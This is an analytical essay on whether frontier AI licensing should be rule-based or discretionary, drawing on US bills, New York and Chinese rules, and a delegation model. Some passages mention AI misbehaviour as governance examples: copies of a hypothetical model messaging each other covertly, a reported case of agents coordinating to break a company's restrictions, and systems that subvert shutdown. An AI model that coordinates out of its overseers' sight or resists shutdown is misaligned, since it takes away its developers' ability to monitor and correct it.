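# Rule-based and discretionary criteria for granting AI development licenses

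## Two ways to decide who may build advanced AI

A license is government permission for an activity that is illegal without it. Banks, airlines and drug makers need one. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licenses for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Such a license would cover training a model, releasing it, or both.

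Any law that licenses AI development has to settle whether an applicant who meets every stated requirement is entitled to a license. Under a shall-issue regime, the agency must approve everyone who meets the published criteria. Under a may-issue regime, officials may still refuse such an applicant, or the law doesn't list requirements that would guarantee approval. In law, discretion is an official's freedom to grant, refuse or delay a license, or to attach conditions to it. Both labels come from American handgun permits. In shall-issue states, the police or sheriff must give a carry permit to anyone who meets the conditions in the statute, while in may-issue states they could refuse someone who met them all.

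### What counts as a license

Several weaker rules resemble licensing, and proposals often mix them together. Simple registration requires a developer to enter its name and its model on a government list, but the agency cannot refuse the entry. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish information, usually about how it tests for dangerous capabilities. California and New York adopted disclosure duties in 2025, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Liability leaves the developer free to act but makes it pay if someone gets hurt. A legislature can also write binding safety standards and have a supervisor fine whoever breaks them. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), this last option differs from licensing in its timing, because the supervisor punishes a breach after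 it happens, whereas a license requirement blocks the activity until the government approves it.

The term "licensing" is used loosely. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a licensing system as one that makes developers "register with a government body", which then requires certain practices of them. An agency holds a licensing power, whatever the statute calls it, if a developer breaks the law by going ahead without the agency's answer. Until the agency answers, its delay has the same effect as a refusal.

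Smith prefers licensing to liability because some AI harms could be so severe that a rule which applies only afterwards comes too late. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, favors liability. It argues that lawsuits show case by case which capabilities and uses cause real injury, and that practitioners can build standards from this information. AEI concedes that this is slower and messier than licensing, but expects it to adapt better and to be less likely to end up shielding established companies from competition. That seems right for small, frequent harms. But liability does little about an engineered pandemic, since no developer could pay for the damage and it would be unacceptable to wait for several pandemics to learn from.

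### Data center, training run, release

Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: a company assembles a large cluster of specialized chips, trains a model on it, and deploys the model to users. A government could require permission at any stage. His example is Microsoft, which supplies the computing hardware for ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which makes it. Microsoft would need a license approving its data center as a place to train models. OpenAI would need a development license to train a model there and, after training, another license to offer the model to customers. One license could instead cover everything from the start, with conditions that apply through release, or the law could require a license only for release and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Anderljung and colleagues add that a license can attach either to the activity or to the company.

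The evidence available to an official depends on which stage is being licensed. An inspector can check a data center's locks, networks and staff against a list. When a developer asks to start a training run, the model does not exist yet, so the criteria have to concern the developer's security, risk assessments and record of incidents. Officials can examine a finished model only after training, which favors a release license. Anderljung and colleagues also consider this the more familiar kind of license, similar to the rule that a company must test a drug before selling it.

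But a release license misses some dangers. Thieves can steal a model during training, and developers often use a model internally or test it on crowdworkers well before launch. Anderljung and colleagues found fewer precedents for requiring permission at the development stage. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security risk assessments, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

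The stage also affects how much power the official has. By the time of release, the developer has already spent its money on training, so the threat of refusal gives the official great leverage, whether the reasons for refusing are good or bad. The effect of revoking a license depends on how the model is distributed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off when it loses its license. But if a developer has posted the model for download, as Meta did with its Llama models, revocation does nothing about the copies already out there.

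### Three choices inside one contrast

The choice between shall-issue and may-issue licensing involves three decisions that legislators can make separately. The first is how precise to make the criteria, which can range from a maximum score on a named test to a phrase such as "no unreasonable danger to the public". The second is whether the agency must approve an applicant who meets the criteria. The third is who can overturn the agency's decision, and how closely that court or official reviews it.

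Larkspur, a hypothetical newcomer, has trained a model and wants to release it. The company has passed an outside security audit and has a plan for reporting incidents, and its model scores below the agency's limits on tests of help with biological weapons and hacking. According to the file, an evaluator also noticed during testing that copies of the model running side by side left each other messages in shared files without being asked. The file also shows that Larkspur's founder has spent the past year attacking the agency's director in the press.

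| Criteria | If the applicant meets them | Who can overturn the decision | Result for Larkspur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise: audit, incident plan, test scores | Agency must approve | A court that checks the scores itself | Larkspur gets its license. The messages count for nothing, and neither does the grudge. |
| Precise, as above | Agency may still refuse | A court that asks only whether the agency had the power to refuse | The director can refuse, and the refusal stands whichever fact moved her. |
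| General: "no unreasonable danger to the public" | Agency must approve | A court that accepts any reasonable finding of danger | The director finds the messages dangerous, so the duty to approve never arises. |
| General, as above | Agency may still refuse | Only the director's political superior | Much depends on who has better friends in government, the founder or the director. |

A law that requires officials to approve any applicant who meets a general criterion is shall-issue on paper. In practice, officials still use their own judgment, because they decide what counts as "unreasonable". The shall-issue label alone therefore gives an applicant little protection. A duty to approve protects Larkspur only if the criteria are precise enough for the company to show it has met them, and if someone outside the agency is willing to check.

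Close review also has a drawback. A court that weighed the evidence afresh might protect Larkspur from the director's grudge, but it might also overturn a correct refusal that rested on weak evidence, such as one evaluator's note about odd messages. Evidence of a danger nobody has encountered before will usually be weak.

Officials with discretion can also approve a model with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues outline a category for models in which testers have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain. The developer would monitor such a model especially closely, perhaps for 12 months, and face limits on providing it to high-risk parties. Such conditions can address a real doubt at fairly low cost, but for a small company that can't afford them, they have the same effect as a refusal.

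### From the 2023 proposals to 2026

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away, according to the U.S. Senate record of the hearing. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, with independent auditors confirming the results. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him, preferred a process modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer would argue that its model's benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside reviewers would ask whether the developer had addressed enough of the dangers.

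The two men agreed that there should be a license but differed on how an agency should decide whether to grant one. If the requirement is a list of tests with pass marks, the agency can be required to approve any model that passes. Weighing benefits against harms leaves much more room for discretion, because someone has to make a new judgment for each model. Christina Montgomery of IBM was less enthusiastic about licensing than either man. She saw no need for a new agency and said only that some AI tools might need a license.

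Altman also discussed who would have to apply for a license. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, which regulators could adjust. He thought a threshold based on capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents, would be more accurate, and he wanted to exempt startups, researchers and open-source developers with less capable models. Even an exact threshold may not specify how regulators would decide which applicants to approve.

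*Frontier AI Regulation* came out the same year, with 24 listed contributors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Of the 2023 proposals, it is closest to shall-issue. A developer would get and keep a deployment license by showing compliance with "a specified set of safety standards", but the standards were barely specified. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that rely as little as possible on an evaluator's discretion, yet they also described drawing out a new model's capabilities as something of an art that requires expert judgment. They advised withholding a model when developers cannot reduce its severe risks "with sufficiently high confidence", and two careful officials could disagree about that. They acknowledged that the tests were immature, and they thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

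Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their one-page framework on September 7, 2023, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office calls for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators did not specify whether a company with all four programs must receive a license.

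Enthusiasm for licensing then faded. Altman returned to Congress in May 2025 and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025), and the states that passed frontier AI laws required disclosure instead of licenses. Hawley and Blumenthal continued their effort with a bill that year. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and set a fine of $1,000,000 a day for developers who deployed a model without taking part in a federal evaluation program.

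The question returned in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered government review before release but settled for a voluntary scheme. The executive order of June 2 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", a phrase that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes in criticizing the administration. Ten days later, the government restricted Anthropic's models through export controls. By the end of the month, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for approval. The export restrictions did not require a new statute, because the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single named exporter by letter, as *License to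 model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) describes. A second letter on Mythos exempted "certain trusted partners" (Mayer Brown, 2026). This process is far more discretionary than licensing based on a published list of tests.

### Favoritism and novel risk

A licensing regime can fail by allowing bad reasons to influence a decision or by excluding good ones, and it can be tested for each failure.

Licensing criteria guard against bad reasons if they resist favoritism, which means treating similar applicants differently because of ties, payments, politics or grudges. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI regulator modeled on the FDA to punish politically disfavored companies, and considers the danger of retaliation particularly high for a product that people use to express themselves. The same test covers incumbent gatekeeping, in which established firms use licensing to keep competitors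 out, possibly without any official breaking a rule. Anderljung and colleagues warn that even a regulator with enough expertise can end up increasing the power of incumbents.

One test of whether a regime decides for good reasons is how well it handles novel risks, which are dangers that the current criteria neither name nor measure. Smith thinks many models will probably show unknown capabilities and weaknesses even after careful evaluation. If he is right, an agency will regularly face cases like Larkspur's, in which no criterion covers the most worrying fact.

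Larkspur's case partly supports the natural guess that shall-issue licensing handles favoritism better and may-issue licensing handles novel risks better. The shall-issue rule made both the director's grudge and the evaluator's note irrelevant. But established companies can help write the published criteria, and the agency will then keep newcomers out even if it applies them with perfect fairness. Discretion, meanwhile, only helps with novel risks that someone notices, and the director could act on the messages only because an evaluator happened to notice them.

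## How AI licensing rules and bills word the decision

Licensing bills often give an agency broad discretion in one section and narrow it in another, so a reader has to compare the sections to learn whether the agency must approve any applicant. In New York's Assembly bill A3356, for example, section 502 gives the state's Department of State "discretion to issue or refuse to issue any license", but section 513 requires the secretary of state, who heads the department, to issue the license once an application is complete.

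### A duty to approve, with an exception for character

The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (A3356) has no computing threshold and covers far more than frontier models. It applies to any "high-risk" system, defined as one that can significantly harm people's liberty, health, finances, privacy or emotions, or could have significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment. The bill's examples include software that recommends medical treatment, scores credit, profiles people for advertising or helps courts make decisions. A company needs a license to operate most of these systems in the state, but the requirement starts at development only for autonomous weapons. If the source code is public, the bill treats the platform hosting it as the operator, so a code-sharing website might have to apply for a license for a system that others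 built.

The applicant pays fees and submits its name and address, the names and addresses of its officers and of the members of an ethics and risk board, and a description of the system's known general uses. The bill requires no test results, security audit or safety plan at this point. The department then reviews the application "substantively", but the bill states no standard for this review. Once the department considers the application complete, the secretary must issue the license, and may refuse only after finding that the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone associated with it, do not "command the confidence of the community".

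Under A3356 as written, the secretary seems unable to refuse a complete application without making a finding about fitness. The department could cite the word "discretion" in section 502, but the same sentence ties that discretion to "the relevant provisions for each license", and the relevant provision uses the word "shall". On this reading, A3356 is a shall-issue bill with a catch-all clause, a general ground for refusal that applies even when the applicant has met every specific requirement. The clause is wide, because a company would struggle to prove that it commands the confidence of the community.

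Larkspur, the hypothetical newcomer from the background section, would do badly under this clause, and for the wrong reason. The clause concerns people's "character and general fitness", so a secretary who resented the founder's attacks in the press could call them evidence of poor character. The evaluator's note about copies of the model leaving each other messages fits the clause much less easily, because it is evidence about the model. The drafters therefore gave the widest discretion where an official with a grudge can use it and where it helps least with a novel risk.

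Other parts of the bill give the secretary more power to deal with novel risks. The secretary may, by regulation, set unique requirements for systems that pose a risk to state or national security, and the bill's examples of such risks range from disrupted infrastructure to "significant harm to the social fabric". The secretary may also suspend a license for up to 30 days without a hearing if there is a substantial risk of public harm. Some systems can't get an ordinary license, including weapons without meaningful human control and software that manipulates people subliminally in ways likely to hurt them. One banned category covers predicting a person's behavior and acting on the prediction in a way that compromises the person's financial interests "without legal justification". An aggressive secretary might apply that to some credit scoring, which the bill elsewhere treats as licensable.

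The secretary can also revoke a license more easily than deny one. Violating any provision of the article is grounds for revocation, and those provisions include a binding code of conduct under which systems "should respect human autonomy" and serve "a diverse range of users". A secretary who had to grant Larkspur's license could find grounds in that code to revoke it.

The deadlines favor companies that already hold a license. A licensee must ask before upgrading its system, but if the secretary doesn't answer within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the upgrade counts as approved. A rejection must include written reasons and steps the company can take to win approval. If the changes are so extensive that they amount to a new version, the review period is 180 business days, with a possible extension of another 180 days. The secretary has no deadline for deciding a first-time application,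 and after a denial only has to notify the applicant and return the license fee. An official with too many applications can therefore leave a newcomer's until last, even without acting in bad faith.

Incumbents might also influence the decision. An advisory council would recommend whether to grant each license, and four of its members would come from the AI industry. The bill requires the department to write rules preventing anyone with "control over the approval" of an application from having an interest in it. Since the council's recommendations aren't binding, a council member from a competing company could argue that they have no such control and the rule doesn't apply to them.

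New York instead adopted a disclosure law for frontier models, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026).

### Scores, judges and auditors

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit, tried to write a permit process based on the model as well as the applicant. In *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it announced a complete draft statute that members of Congress could borrow from. The statute would create a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The blogger thezvi went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*.

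The draft sorts AI systems into four levels of concern. A system is initially of low concern if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 computing operations, and its developer has no obligations to the agency. Above that threshold, the system is of medium concern, and its developer must register the training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system reaches 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, it becomes high-concern and needs permits, so the developer must stop training. The draft leaves the definition of the top level to the agency, which would have 12 months to write it and 30 months to set deployment requirements.

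High-concern systems need up to four permits, one each for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each permit covers one model or one collection of hardware, and a substantial change requires a new application. Developers of specialized tools for tasks such as weather forecasting or fraud detection can use a fast-track form of less than two pages. thezvi objects that the fast track depends on a system's intended use when it should depend on what the system can do. The list of eligible tools includes image generators, for instance. Jules Robins, another reader of the draft, adds that a developer might train a powerful model for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, and end up with broad abilities in the model.

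Officials would score permit applications against rubrics, or lists of factors to grade. For deployment, the factors include evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably behaves as its developers intend), a plan to monitor it and shut it down, the chance that it could copy itself or survive on its own, and the danger that it could help with bioweapons or hacking. The draft leaves out most of the actual requirements. The agency would write the scoring rules, decide what it takes to be approved, and update the criteria at least once a year.

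One factor is the applicant's own "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. thezvi concludes that "you are not entitled to this permit merely for following the rules". An administration could use the factor to deny a permit to Elon Musk or to exclude newcomers. That reading seems right, because a company that has never released a frontier model has no reputation for releasing them safely, so even an honest official would probably score it below an established lab.

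The draft does limit officials' ability to act on a grudge. Three judges, chosen at random from a pool appointed by the agency's director, would decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. Senior officials couldn't own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. This would help Larkspur, because a hostile director could no longer decide the case alone, although she would still have appointed everyone in the pool. A drawback of random panels is that two similar applicants may draw judges with different standards.

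The draft also covers unexpected developments. A developer applying for a training permit is scored on whether it has a theory predicting how the model's capabilities will develop and a plan for handling any departure from the prediction, possibly by halting training and telling the government. If Larkspur hadn't predicted the messages in shared files, its own plan should have required it to report them, even if no rubric mentioned them. This is a clever way to write a rule about unknown risks, but it depends on the developer making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

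Discretion also sometimes helps an applicant. By thezvi's count, a developer that publishes its model's weights would fail five of the eight deployment factors, because it couldn't trace the copies, monitor them or shut them down. Strict scoring would rule out open release of any high-concern model, but the draft forbids "automatic determinations" and tells officials to weigh the difficulty of withdrawing an open model against the benefits of open development. Such a developer would have some chance of approval, but only if the judges were sympathetic.

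thezvi is torn about all this, and the reason matters for any shall-issue bill. If an agency must approve everyone who technically qualifies, the rules have to be safe even in the hands of a company that looks for ways around them, so they will be stricter for careful companies as well. An agency that may judge character can be more lenient with applicants it trusts, at the price of deciding whom to trust. Pressed to choose, thezvi would turn more of the scored factors into hard requirements.

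A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, that relies on private auditors. Before a developer could get a deployment permit, independent auditors would have to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophic outcomes were adequate, and a new federal office would review the audit. This looks closer to shall-issue, since an applicant could show a certificate instead of waiting for a score. But a successful audit would not guarantee a permit, because the office could first require additional safeguards, and the announcement sets no limit on what it could require.

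The 2025 draft applies only to the largest general-purpose systems and exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. This protects newcomers better than any fairness rule could, because most of them would never have to apply. The opening statement of an earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, likewise said that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". But if Larkspur spent $900 million on training, nobody would audit its model for a permit, and the evaluator's note about the messages would never reach the federal office. Spending is also a poor measure of danger if training gets cheaper, and an exemption that made sense in 2025 could exempt quite capable models a few years later.

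### Testing without a pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal called for a licensing body in 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, instead sets up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Hawley introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It requires developers to take part in the program and to give the energy secretary whatever is needed to run it, which can include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that hasn't complied may not deploy its model. The bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the company access to the model, including through open release.

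Under S. 2938, the program tests a model for the likelihood of serious incidents, has expert teams try to break its safeguards and gives the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no pass mark and does not make deployment depend on the report's findings, so a developer would not violate it by immediately releasing a model that did as badly as possible on every test.

It is unusually clear that an applicant who meets every listed requirement can go ahead. An official with a grudge can't refuse Larkspur, because it doesn't need approval. The program might well detect the messages, but it could do no more than report them to Larkspur and Congress.

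The bill leaves room for delay that one sentence on timing would prevent. It doesn't say when a developer has finished participating, and it gives the department no deadline for completing its tests. Suppose the department is halfway through testing Larkspur's model and keeps asking for more training data. Larkspur could argue that it is participating and may therefore deploy. The department could reply that participation includes waiting for the tests to end. Given the bill's daily fines, most companies would wait, and the program would work as a license with no criteria and no time limit.

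S. 2938 leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A good argument for this order is that a legislature that sets pass marks before it has any data will probably choose bad ones, but dangerous models can go on sale while the data comes in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a definition, absent from S. 2938, that requires someone to compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk.

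### Permission before there are criteria

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to introduce a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3, 2026 press release from Sanders' office. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established "clear rules" and a process for reviewing models.

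*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives no criteria for passing the review. It doesn't define "advanced" AI or specify who would, so a developer can't tell from it whether the pause applies to its next model. It also doesn't guarantee approval to developers who follow the eventual rules. The agency could write a shall-issue rule or a may-issue rule. It could also go without a rule indefinitely, because the summary sets no deadline for the agency to finish, and the pause continues until it does.

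The summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. Because "a broad range" is vague, officials could argue that some models already on sale qualify, and their developers could argue that none does. The classification matters because the penalties are up to 20 years in prison for a person and the "corporate death penalty" for a company.

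The two documents also differ on how they treat AI systems that can subvert shutdown commands. In the press release, the ban extends to systems with dangerous abilities such as this one, so a company whose model resists being turned off would have committed a crime. In the summary, the company would instead have to remove the ability under the new agency's supervision.

A general pause guards against favoritism much better than case-by-case permission does, because officials can't approve anyone, including their friends. But its effects could still be uneven. If the pause covers only development, as the wording suggests, companies that have already finished a model could keep selling it while newcomers couldn't train one.

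A pause is also the only approach here that doesn't require anyone to notice a novel risk. The sponsors cite an incident that resembles Larkspur's on a much larger scale, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents sent one another tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. No permit criterion written a year earlier would have mentioned a message board for agents. A pause before the agents' training would have prevented the episode, but it would also have prevented every harmless training run. It also protects people only until the agency lifts it, and they then depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

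On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory had no criteria for granting permission, no test for reliability, no application form and no deadline for an answer. Within days, a minister explained on social media that the requirement applied to large platforms and not to startups, though the advisory's text contained no such exemption. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models instead.

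The episode was too short to show how Indian officials would have used the power, but it does show the weakness of the wording. Companies learned from a minister's post who had to apply, and a later post could have changed that. Developers in the United States face a milder version of the problem. The Trump administration reportedly finalized its voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026 but, according to the Center for American Progress, declined to make it public.

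### Published scores and an official's decision in China

China has run the largest approval system for generative AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services for the public, so a company that only uses a model internally doesn't need to file. A provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

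China has also published pass marks, in a technical document that its national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

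These figures limit officials' discretion only if the forbidden content is precisely defined, and some of it is not. It includes incitement to subvert state power and damage to the country's image, so someone has to judge each answer before anyone can calculate a percentage. An official who dislikes an applicant could judge the same thousand answers more harshly.

China's regulator has a weaker duty to approve generative models than the country's general rules on algorithm filing suggest. Those rules resemble shall-issue rules because they require the regulator to accept a complete filing within 30 working days. For generative models, officials also review the model itself, and the Interim Measures don't entitle a provider to approval for reaching the published scores.

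By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had approved 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. It publishes only the services it approves, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or check whether officials treated similar applicants alike. The number of approvals shows that the system isn't a ban in practice, but not that it is fair, since a regulator could approve hundreds of services and still keep out the few it disliked.

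### Which American text comes closest to shall-issue

| Text | Criteria | If the applicant meets them | Who can overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York A3356 | Complete application, fees, good character | Secretary must approve, unless she finds the applicant unfit | The department hears appeals against its own decisions |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Scored rubrics that the agency writes and updates | Judges weigh the application as a whole | An appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then the courts |
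| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Private audit of safeguards | Federal office may still require more safeguards | Not specified in the announcement |
| S. 2938 | Take part in testing, hand over materials | Developer may deploy, whatever the results | No approval or refusal to overturn |
| Sanders-Casar bill | None until the new agency writes them | Nobody can qualify before then | Not specified in the summary |

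Of the texts that create a license, A3356 has the wording closest to a shall-issue rule, since it alone requires an official to approve a complete application. But it is a poor model for a shall-issue regime. Outside the banned categories, the developers of a safe system and a dangerous one would file much the same application, and the only ground for refusing a complete application from an otherwise eligible company is the vaguest phrase in the licensing sections. If "participate" doesn't mean waiting for the department to finish, S. 2938 comes closer in effect, because it includes no power to refuse and anyone who does what it lists may release a model.

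None of the five combines a duty to approve with safety criteria that an applicant could check in advance. Their exact numbers mostly determine who has to apply: 10^24 operations and 80% on a benchmark in the 2024 draft, and $1 billion of training costs in its successor. A developer can use these to work out whether it needs a permit, but it can't tell whether it will get one until an agency writes the rubrics, safeguards or rules.

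## When a fixed rule does better than a regulator's judgment

The American bills leave their safety criteria unwritten. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much work it takes to write criteria in advance and how well officials would judge a model without them.

### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying a standard

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the content of a command in advance, from standards, which leave an official or a court to fill it in later. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to settle their content first, while standards usually cost more to apply, because each person has to work out what the standard requires and an adjudicator later has to do the same.

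A government writes a rule once but applies it in every case, so the extra cost of writing a precise rule is worth paying when cases are frequent and similar. Suppose a precise test for bioweapons risk would cost an agency $10 million more to write than a phrase such as "no unreasonable danger", but would save $200,000 on each application. The agency would recover the extra cost after 50 applications. At China's 2024 rate of approvals, that would take about three months. An American agency that licensed only frontier models might receive a dozen applications a year, and it might have to rewrite the test before it received 50.

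Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. With a standard, the specific requirements are settled only afterwards. If a release license has a vague criterion, the developer learns what the criterion means only after paying for training.

Kaplow points out that how detailed a criterion is and when it is set are separate matters, and the two are easy to confuse in AI bills. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, for instance, is long and detailed but leaves its scoring rules for later.

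### How specific to be about frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this debate to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They place specific rules at one end of a spectrum and broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", at the other. They then choose a point on the spectrum for each requirement separately, since one law can sensibly be specific about some things and broad about others.

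The framework starts with four questions whose answers limit how specific a requirement should be: whether experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what behavior would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how well developers' incentives match the public interest. Another four questions help decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details: what expertise each body has, what its incentives are, how quickly it can update the requirement, and whether anyone above it can supervise its work.

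Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They think reporting rules can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what information governments need, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. But they think requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract for now, because the methods are changing quickly and a developer usually knows best how to draw out its own model's abilities. This is a difficulty for shall-issue licensing, which most needs precise criteria for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

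Overall, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight by regulators with considerable discretion, then moving toward rules as best practices emerge. American nuclear regulation instead began with detailed rules and moved toward principles from the 1990s, once it was clear that the rules were burdensome and hadn't prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note that the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas most expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies.

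"From Principles to Rules" recommends that frontier AI regulation start with high-level principles. This advice rests on seven listed assumptions, and according to the paper, a more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are wrong. One is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, because there are only a few of them and they are worth billions. That seems fair for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it could be false for a newcomer, since investors may not pay for a training run if nobody can tell them what the agency will accept.

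The seven assumptions don't include the regulator's impartiality. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles can lead to "regulatory bias or arbitrariness", and they warn about industry capture, but their framework gives no way to tell how much bias would be too much.

### How much bias is too much

In a simple economic model of this problem, a principal, here the legislature, lets a better-informed agent, here the regulator, make a decision even though the two want somewhat different things. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Holmström introduced the problem in 1977. In the version studied in *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal can't commit to payments that depend on what the agent does, and can only choose which decisions to permit. That fits licensing fairly well, because Congress doesn't pay regulators bonuses for correctly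 refusing licenses.

Let t be a model's true danger, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The regulator chooses how strictly to treat the model, from approval without conditions, through monitoring and limits on access, toward refusal. The right strictness equals t. A hostile regulator can go above 1, which is harsher than even the most dangerous model warrants. The loss from a wrong decision is the square of the error, so a mistake twice as large causes four times the loss.

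Suppose the legislature imposes the same strictness on every model. Its best choice is 0.5, the average danger, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If a regulator instead sees the danger t exactly but adds a bias b, she chooses t + b and her loss is always b². Her judgment beats the rule if b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. A bias of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.040, about half the loss under the rule, and a bias of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.160, nearly twice the loss under the rule.

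A fairly biased regulator can therefore beat a rule that ignores all the evidence, but licensing criteria usually take some evidence into account. If a reliable test sorted models into a safer half and a more dangerous half, the law could set a strictness of 0.25 for the safer half and 0.75 for the other. The rule's loss would fall to 1/48, or about 0.021, and the regulator would beat it only with a bias below 0.14. If the test could sort models into four equal groups, the regulator's bias would have to be below 0.07. Better tests strengthen the case for rules if they measure the danger that matters, but they may miss it when the risk is novel.

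### Judgment between a floor and a ceiling

A legislature can also let the regulator decide within published limits. Suppose she tends to be too strict, and the law sets a ceiling c. She chooses t + b when that is below the ceiling, and c otherwise. Her loss is still b² for models with a danger below c − b. For the rest it is (c − t)². The average over all models is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

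As the ceiling c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The loss at that ceiling is b² − (4/3)b³. These formulas hold for a bias of up to 0.5. At 0.5, the ceiling affects every model and amounts to the fixed rule. Ball and Gao give a general condition that leads to the same ceiling, which is that it should be right on average for the models it affects. With a bias of 0.2, for example, a ceiling of 0.8 restrains the regulator on models with a danger between 0.6 and 1, and their average danger is 0.8.

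The fixed rule at 0.5 loses 0.083 whatever the regulator's bias.

| Regulator's bias | Loss with free judgment | Best ceiling | Share of models it affects | Loss with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 |

The ceiling helps most when the bias is moderate. At a bias of 0.3, free judgment and the fixed rule do about equally badly, and judgment under a ceiling does much better than either. At 0.4, the ceiling more than halves the regulator's loss, but it leaves her so little freedom that the result is only slightly better than the fixed rule.

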